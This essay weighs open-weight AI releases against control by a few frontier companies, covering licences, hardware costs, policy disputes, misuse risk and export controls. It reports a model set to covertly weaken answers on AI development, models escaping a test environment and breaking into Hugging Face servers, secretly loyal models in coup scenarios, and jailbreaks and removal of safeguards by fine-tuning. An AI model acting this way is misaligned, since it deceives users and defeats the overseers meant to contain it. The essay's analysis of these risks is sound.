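# Open-weight AI and whether only a few companies should control frontier systems

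## Open and closed models, and how the dispute arose

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them has the working model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. At the end of 2026, the most capable models, usually called frontier models, are closed, and most come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that these models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average since January 2026.

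People disagree about whether only a few companies should control the most capable AI systems. Some want these systems to stay with a few companies that governments can watch. Others see those companies as the danger. Many of them hope open weights will bring competition and outside scrutiny, though some doubt that publishing weights shifts much power away from those companies.

### What weights are, and who controls them

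A language model breaks text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and passes the numbers through a long series of multiplications by its weights. The result is a probability for each possible next token. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The trained model can then run without the training data.

*The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the software consultancy Scott Logic, cites outside estimates that training cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so a developer that publishes them, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, gives away what it spent that money to produce.

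A developer that keeps its model's weights private decides who may use the model and at what price. It can log and filter requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. The case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, shows how far this control reaches. According to Scott Logic, Anthropic had set the model to give weaker answers to some requests without telling the user. Three days after the launch, the US government, believing that users could defeat the model's safeguards, gave the company 90 minutes to restrict access, and Anthropic took the model offline. For people worried about misuse, the control worked, but it also meant that a supplier and a government could switch off a model within two hours when businesses had built their products on it.

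In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer who makes a model's weights public gives up the ability to control access, monitor use and roll back the release. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, so this is partly an admission by an interested party. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can fine-tune the model, or train it further to change its behaviour, and can remove its refusals this way. The developer may never learn of it. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall copies that are already on other people's machines.

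Developers lose the same control over an open model whether the person fine-tuning it means well or badly. DeepSeek had trained its R1 model to follow Chinese content rules, and the model refused questions about Tiananmen Square. Scott Logic recounts that Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned the published weights to remove or reduce that censorship. Someone who wanted to remove the model's limits on weapons questions would start from the same weights.

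### Why most "open source" models are not open source

In software, open source means that anyone may read the source code, change it and pass it on. Developers and journalists often use the term more loosely for any AI model with downloadable weights. The usual standard is *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative published in 2024. It requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. They must also release the weights, the code used to prepare the training data and train the model, and all the training data they can legally share. If they cannot share some data, such as patient records, they must describe it in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a similar set from its own files.

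Few models meet the definition. When volunteers tested it, five models qualified, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the EleutherAI collective. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because of missing components, restrictive licences or both. The Open Source Initiative described these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable, more recent open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. This finding is more telling because Mozilla campaigns for open models. A Swiss public consortium has shown that full openness is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model, but companies near the frontier have not done the same.

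Some critics think even this standard is too low. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) objected that the standard lets developers keep training data secret. He considers the data a neural network's source code because they program it. The Open Source Initiative rejects this comparison. It adds that laws that allow training on a text often forbid redistributing it, so requiring developers to release all their data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The leading open-weight models don't meet either side's standard.

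Licences are the other obstacle. Llama 2's licence required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for separate terms. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is looser for most people but stricter for Moonshot's rivals. According to the licence text on the company's *Kimi-K3* page, anyone may run, change and sell the model, but a business that hosts models for others and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) credited the company with calling the release "open weight" and never "open source".

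A firm with K3's weights can run the model for as long as it likes, and nobody else can take away or alter its copy. But the firm cannot see what went into the training, and it cannot rebuild the model or train the next one from what Moonshot published. It has to wait until Moonshot chooses to release a successor, as the company did with K3.1 Pro. Those weights were out by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

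### The layers of the industry, and what it takes to run a free model

Chips are the bottom layer of the industry, and Nvidia is their leading supplier. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy chips by the hundred thousand and rent out computing power, or compute. Developers use this compute to train models. Inference providers run finished models on their own computers and sell the output by the million tokens. The top layer is the applications people use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and search tools.

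Many companies work at several layers. Google works at all of them, and Moonshot develops models, sells their output and runs an app. How a company earns its money affects what it wants from open models. Alibaba built its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, Scott Logic writes, and Meta, which makes its money from advertising, had no need to charge for Llama. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, open or closed. A company that earns its money mainly by selling access to its closed models has the most to lose when a similar model is free to download.

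Kimi K3 is free to download but not to run, because it needs so much memory. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. Moonshot compresses most of them to about four bits each, but the download is still 1.56 terabytes. To answer at a usable speed, a computer has to hold all of that in the fast memory attached to its chips. A machine with 32 gigabytes of this memory could hold about 2 percent of the model.

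The model's design reduces the calculation it needs but not the memory. K3 is a "mixture of experts" whose weights form 896 groups, or experts, and it picks 16 of them for each token. NVIDIA says K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, under 4 percent of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommended running the model on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, but it can run on fewer. One user reported on the discussion board of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page running it on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of those chips, the usual number in one server, would have had too little memory for the weights alone. The sixteen-chip system produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total when 54 requests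 ran at once. At the higher rate, it would produce some 530,000 tokens an hour, which would sell for about $8 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. This is a rough floor, because the chips were an older type that handles K3's number format poorly, output was still rising as the user added requests, and providers also charge for input. Still, it suggests why most people who use K3 will rent it from someone with a large, well-tuned installation.

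On the day K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven inference providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. Smaller open-weight models need far less hardware but are less capable. On the composite index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

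### From GPT-2 to the letters of July 2026

The argument over release began in 2019, when OpenAI, then known for publishing its research, announced GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and OpenAI released it in stages over nine months. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a paid service, and it never published the model's weights.

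Meta moved toward open models, at first unintentionally. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them to the public. Hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. Meta responded by releasing Llama 2 more openly that summer, allowing commercial use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later argued in an essay that wide distribution of powerful AI was safer than central control, while OpenAI had cited safety as a reason to keep its models closed.

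The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 turned a disagreement among developers into a market and geopolitical issue. DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known abroad, had published the weights of a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, and it sold access for about a thirtieth of the price. Nvidia lost some $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI and Microsoft said they had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, meaning it had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scott Logic notes that they never made the evidence public. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It kept its most capable systems closed, as did Google, which also has a family of open-weight models.

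Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Within three days, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. That shortage helps explain why Moonshot decided to release the weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that US export controls on chips have limited what Chinese laboratories can run themselves, and that publishing the weights lets them use computing capacity that others have paid for. Moonshot can keep selling access to K3 in the meantime.

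Scott Logic wrote that the gap between open and closed models "had closed entirely", but Moonshot ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall in its own launch post. K3 was still close enough to cause alarm in Washington, where the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

Three public statements followed within five days, all covered in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). On July 24, Microsoft led an industry letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. The 235 companies that signed included Nvidia and, after some hesitation, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. On July 27, the day K3's weights came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban on open models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support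 open-weight AI ban*). The next day, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Mozilla wrote that the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Two claims about concentration

People in this dispute use "concentration" for two different claims and often switch between them. The first is a recommendation that only a few companies hold frontier models, because a few known developers are easier to secure, test and, if necessary, stop. The second is a complaint that only a few companies have these models and are accountable to nobody. Signers of the industry letter came close to the second claim when they warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

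A person can accept both. Most countries let only a few operators run nuclear plants and inspect those operators closely, and someone might want the same for frontier AI while thinking today's inspection of AI is far too weak. Someone else might reject both because they think the field is already competitive and should stay that way.

The complaint has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that only a few companies hold frontier models, which can be checked with data on market shares and capabilities. The second is that these companies answer to nobody, which depends on oversight, meaning the power of someone outside a company to inspect, correct or stop what it does. The number of companies does not determine how much oversight they face, since an industry with one company could have more of it than an industry with twenty.

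Publishing weights affects how many companies control frontier systems much more directly than it affects oversight of those companies. K3's release made a near-frontier model available to anyone with the hardware to run it, but it gave no one new power to inspect or stop what OpenAI or Anthropic does with a model it has not released. The number of companies also depends on whether one counts those that sell a model's output or those that can train the model. Seven companies were selling K3's output on the day its weights came out, but only one had been able to train it.

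## The case for keeping frontier models in few hands

When Moonshot published K3's weights, it gave up any say over what people do with them. Those who want frontier models to stay in few hands think that, above some level of capability, no developer should do this. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
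3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies.
4. In some fields, attackers can move faster than defenders.
5. Outsiders can inspect a few companies or laboratories, and stop them if necessary.

The first three apply to any open-weight model, even a harmless one. They become worrying only if a model can help someone do great damage before others can prevent it, which makes the fourth especially important. The fifth matters because keeping a model closed does little good if nobody is watching the company that holds it.

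### What a developer gives up

The most detailed account of what happens after release is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. The paper points out that users may have a reason to refuse corrections. Updates to ordinary software usually make it work better, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and people who want that ability will keep the old version.

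Removing a safeguard can be very easy. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter for unsafe content, and a user could disable it by deleting one line of code. Adding a dangerous ability by fine-tuning takes more work, since someone has to collect suitable training data and know how to use it. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret, so publishing one model can weaken the safeguards on others.

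A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can read the data its customers upload and give different people different abilities. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do neither for people who download them and run the model themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

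K3's size restores a little of this control, because inference providers can log and filter requests from people who rent access to it. But a well-funded attacker could rent chips and run the weights privately, and might not need the chips for long, since finding one critical flaw may be enough to disrupt a piece of infrastructure.

### When attack is easier than defence

Publishing software usually helps defenders, because many people look for flaws, a fix is often quick to write, and automatic updates deliver it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, give five factors for judging whether publication helps defenders in other fields: whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good defences exist, and how hard those defences are to spread. Seger and colleagues apply these factors to capable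 AI models and tentatively conclude that publishing them is less likely to favour defenders than publishing ordinary software, because nobody fully understands how the models work and fixes are rarely complete.

Biology is the example that worries people most. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. He argued that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. The industry letter supporting open weights had argued that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question.

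The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Almost everyone would leave such a bomb alone, but a few people would use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and cities would be destroyed.

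The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people have access. If each of *N* holders independently has a chance *p* of using a weapon, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of an attack is about one in 100,000 with ten holders and 63 percent with a million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but for any small chance of misuse, a large enough group will almost certainly include someone who uses the weapon.

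Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and working together. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. An invention could qualify even if it were harder to use than the glass bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same people could release a germ that killed billions, a single success would devastate civilisation.

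He calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Hanson questioned whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned about the costs of relying too much on governance.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI, has compared publishing frontier models to selling fissile material in hardware stores, according to the online history Neuron Makers. The comparison works in one respect, because model weights, like plutonium, are the part that is hard to make. Weights are also much easier to copy than plutonium, so one leak can supply everybody. But ordinary hardware store customers have no use for plutonium, whereas most people who download a model want to write code or run a business with it. Finding out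 how much today's open models would help an attacker requires measurement.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who accept these premises can still disagree about what to do. Amodei draws the mildest conclusion, that developers should have to test every capable model before release. He rejects a ban on open-weight models, and in the Anthropic statement he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses.

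His larger fear is that an authoritarian government will build better models than the United States has and use them for war or repression. Such a government could keep the weights secret, so a rule about open models would not help. He wants the US to keep advanced chips from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation. To address misuse, he wants mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", with less capable ones exempt.

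A stricter position is that nobody should publish weights above some level of capability. Hinton's nuclear comparison supports this, since nobody proposes to test plutonium and then sell it. Seger and colleagues concluded that developers should not open some future models, "at least not initially", though these might become safe to publish once societies had better defences. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued for nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, as states try to do with nuclear material. They warned of the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists". Dan Hendrycks runs a safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers.

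The strongest version of the case is that only a few licensed or state-run projects should develop frontier models at all. People accused of wanting this are easier to find than people who defend it. Seger and colleagues mention licensing, but only as one of several tools governments might use, along with fines and liability law. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that a developer with a long lead could pause to make its system safe, while in a close race a less careful rival would overtake it. That is a reason to want fewer developers, but he did not recommend restricting development to a closed group, and he saw it as an advantage of openness that a small group would be less likely to capture the future. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not fit this position neatly either, because it warns that a sudden advance by one state could lead to war.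 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes beyond licensing and aims to keep even today's leading companies from building superintelligence too soon.

For open models, mandatory testing may have nearly the same effect as a capability line. A closed model with dangerous abilities can pass if its filters and monitoring work, but an open model can't rely on either. Seger and colleagues want assessors to consider what a model could do after someone has fine-tuned it, so an open model would pass only if nobody could bring out the dangerous abilities. Amodei hopes that better training methods will make this possible, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. If they don't, the most capable open models will fail, and enforcing the test will mean banning them.

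A testing law would also be hard to enforce. An American law would not bind Moonshot in Beijing, and anyone could download Moonshot's weights once they were online. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

The software developer Tom Bedor is less hopeful. In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (2026), he recalls that the US government treated strong encryption as military technology in the 1990s and restricted its export, but the tools spread anyway and the government later relaxed its rules. The precedent fits models that are already public. It is less convincing for models that nobody has trained yet, because one programmer could write an encryption program, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that a government can count.

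### The encryption flaws of December 2026

When only a few companies hold frontier models, they can coordinate how dangerous knowledge is disclosed, as a recent case shows. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

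The companies did not name any algorithm. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and strengthened the safeguards on their own models so that the models would not help anyone develop similar attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

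In July, Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December weaknesses did, so publishing those methods would have helped attackers before everyone else had time to switch.

If the two models had been open, anyone with enough hardware could have looked for the same weaknesses, and nobody could have added safeguards to the copies. The case therefore supports keeping such models closed, at least for a while. It also suggests that the secret won't last, because if two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third can too. The companies made a similar point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". In Bostrom's story of the glass bomb, physicists try to keep the discovery secret but fail because scientists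 in other countries also make it.

It is hard to say how much time the companies have gained. If Epoch AI's average lag of four months applies to this skill and is counted from the announcement, an open model could find the weaknesses in April 2027, while Anthropic and OpenAI might still be moving their own systems. It could take longer, because the models that found the weaknesses were not yet on sale.

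The encryption case is weaker evidence that outsiders can inspect the companies that hold frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI decided with the officials they consulted what the public would learn. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objected that knowledge of the flaws was becoming the "private holding" of the two laboratories and those officials. The public warnings were also confusing. On December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, and joined two other federal bodies in another that found no immediate and widespread threat. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and the price of Bitcoin plunged. A bank could not tell from the companies' statement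 which of its systems had the flaw.

The companies that hold frontier models also have to keep control of them. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that the leading laboratories should show they can contain their own systems before asking for restrictions on open ones. OpenAI did have the means to respond, and it paused parts of its training for two weeks and added controls.

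### Whether free models would starve the frontier

Dean Ball, who runs strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, objects to open models mainly for economic reasons rather than the risk of misuse. After K3 appeared, he called them "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), he reasons that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones but slow progress at the frontier. A company spends billions on a training run because it expects to charge a high price for the result. If a free model soon does the same job, the company can't charge that price, and investors have less reason to fund the next run.

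Ball went on to predict that the state might provide AI as "digital public infrastructure" once there was no private business left in building models. He called this "full AI communism" and "one probable outcome" of a world where open models dominate, in a passage that BuzzMachine's *AI Communism* quotes in order to mock it.

One economic argument for keeping frontier models in few hands is that innovation requires some monopoly profit, an idea Bostrom traced in 2017 to Joseph Schumpeter. But Bostrom also listed reasons why companies do research that others can copy: they learn from it, can profit before the copies arrive, and may sell something else that becomes more valuable when the invention is free. He could not say in general whether a rule in favour of openness would speed up or slow down research.

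Ball's critics rely mostly on the last of those reasons. Stout points to Linux, the free operating system on which companies built Android and much of cloud computing. Bedor lists firms that would gain from paying for open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, start-ups sell services around them, and Google and Meta might gain if free models weakened a competitor's advertising business. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself. Stout argues that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they value them, and that if they switch to free ones, the extra quality was not worth the price.

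That last reply is incomplete, because people can value an invention highly and still not pay the inventor if a free copy arrives soon enough. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, since thousands of contributors built it piece by piece, while someone has to pay for a training run up front.

Revenue figures so far do little to support Ball's argument. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). DeepSeek had released R1 a year and a half earlier. But K3 was only weeks old, and it competed more closely with the frontier models of its day than most earlier open models had.

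Even if Ball is right, his argument is hard to reconcile with the safety case, because people who fear that AI is advancing too fast might welcome anything that makes the next training run harder to fund.

### The charge of self-interest

Ball works for OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models, but critics have directed the charge of self-interest mainly at Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses it of regulatory capture, in this case using fear of AI to win rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its competitors cannot. He said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", like the American offices that license drivers, and models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers carried on. According to Kahn, Sacks summed up the dispute by writing that Amodei finds frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side finds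 it "too powerful to centralize".

Another investor, Gavin Baker, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

Anthropic has a commercial motive to make this argument, since free models can take its customers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that it was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the industry letter. But signing proved little about a company's motives. Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI also signed, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* repeated an unsourced claim that it was still lobbying against open weights. Anthropic's motive also doesn't make the argument wrong. Bostrom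 and Seger's group, researchers with no frontier model to sell, had made most of it years earlier.

Amodei's rejection of a ban counts against the simplest version of the charge. A ban would give a few American companies "a legally protected moat", as Stout puts it, and Amodei agrees that it would shield them from competition. He also says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models.

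This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for Moonshot. The open models that could cost Anthropic the most revenue are close to the frontier, and the test would apply to them. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back the same competitors.

Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much regulation hurts competition. San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, even if the big chains find the rules easier to follow. The comparison seems fair for most AI companies, since compute costs keep far more of them from the frontier than a safety test would. But a safety test could hurt a developer of open models more. If Anthropic failed one, it could improve its filters and try again, while Moonshot might not be able to publish its model at all.

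## The case that control by a few companies is itself the danger

Critics of leaving frontier models with a few companies mostly accept that AI could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, but they also worry about concentrated control. A company can decide on its own who gets a capability and on what terms. When many people depend on one supplier, a fault or a change of policy affects all of them at once. Insiders with a system far better than anyone else's could use it to seize power. And a government that wants to control AI, for good reasons or bad, needs to command only a few companies.

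Nobody is known to have tried to seize power this way. The other three things all happened in some form to the same model within four days in June 2026.

### Who decides who gets a capability

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it also published a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage that caused the controversy. Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic notified users when a weaker model would answer their risky questions about hacking or biology, but it didn't tell them when Fable deliberately weakened its answers about frontier AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according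 to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Hiding the limit also had a practical benefit, because a safeguard that users can see and probe has to be sturdier and takes longer to build.

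The hidden restriction drew fierce criticism. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use the model for frontier research, which would help the leading company pull further ahead. Dean Ball, then at a think tank, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised almost at once. By June 11 it had rewritten the system card, and it announced that it would now visibly redirect flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It kept the restriction itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) wished the company had dropped it.

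Andy Konwinski criticises this decision in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wrote the essay later in June, after the government had forced Fable offline, but he objects to the hidden limit and does not discuss the suspension. He thinks making the limit visible misses the point, because "the problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

Every business decides what to sell and to whom, so Konwinski needs to show that AI is different. He compares it to railways and electricity, which people could not easily do without, and argues that the alternatives are disappearing. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. If he is right, a refusal from one of a few companies can end a line of research. In June 2026, though, a chip designer refused by Fable could still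 turn to OpenAI or Google, or use an open model.

Konwinski, who does not want "openness at all costs", proposes a research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies that would give independent scientists enough compute to work at the frontier. His model is the early internet, which stayed open because people like Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission. The comparison has the same weakness as the one with Linux, because someone has to pay for each training run. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas the companies had overlooked. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which build products on other developers' models.

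### Many users, one supplier

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. If they have ten unrelated suppliers, the chance that all ten systems fail on any given day is one in 10^20. If they share a supplier, all ten will fail together three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but hospitals with separate suppliers can send patients to each other when one system fails, which they can't do when every system fails at once.

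A supplier's decision can spread as a fault can. On June 12, Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone, and the company says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Customers lost the best version but could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which kept working. Smaller changes spread too. Goldman reports that developers had complained earlier in the year that Anthropic quietly altered its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

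Open weights protect users if a developer withdraws a model, but they do less to protect against shared faults. Every company that runs Kimi K3, for example, is exposed to the same flaws. To guard against such faults, users need several unrelated models, some of which could be closed.

### Insiders with exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the most alarming argument against leaving control of frontier AI to a few companies. Seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work.

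They describe three ways this might happen. In one, a head of state or a general openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. A robot army would have no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Another way is for someone inside an AI company to train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it serves that person while appearing to serve its customers. Armies and ministries might adopt the model because it performs well. If developers then use it to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a single act of sabotage could spread through much of a government.

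The last way requires only exclusive access, not hidden training. The leaders of an AI project could have a system that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, while nobody else has anything close. They could run a huge number of copies at once. If AI also does most of the research on better AI, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival or government could catch up.

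The argument depends on systems more capable across these fields than any yet on sale, and even a brilliant plan needs people or machines to carry it out. The argument also depends on how far apart the developers are. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the encryption weaknesses they announced in December 2026, so neither was the only one that knew about them. Two rivals at about the same level can watch each other, which is harder when one is far ahead.

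Fable's hidden limit has some bearing on secret loyalties. The limit served a company policy, not an individual plotter, and Anthropic disclosed it. But it showed that a developer can ship a popular model that treats some users differently in ways those users can't detect, and a plotter would leave this out of the system card.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against using AI for a coup, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires publishing weights. Anthropic already shares Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable but fewer safeguards, with selected organisations. Such sharing is a weak check, though, if the company picks the recipients.

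Publishing a model's weights would end exclusive access to it, but only from the day of release, and insiders might have used it for months by then. Release would also give the same system to generals and presidents, whom the report describes as likely plotters alongside the heads of AI companies.

### A government with few companies to command

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter forbade the company to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

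Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. The immediate cause of the export controls was a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, or a way round Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, it gave access to the stronger model's full hacking ability, and an unnamed official blamed the company for dismissing the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

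Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department had no comparable way to switch off. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but outsiders could test its claim about other models.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the grounds for such a worldwide licence requirement "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order, and members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask about what they called a significant new use of export controls.

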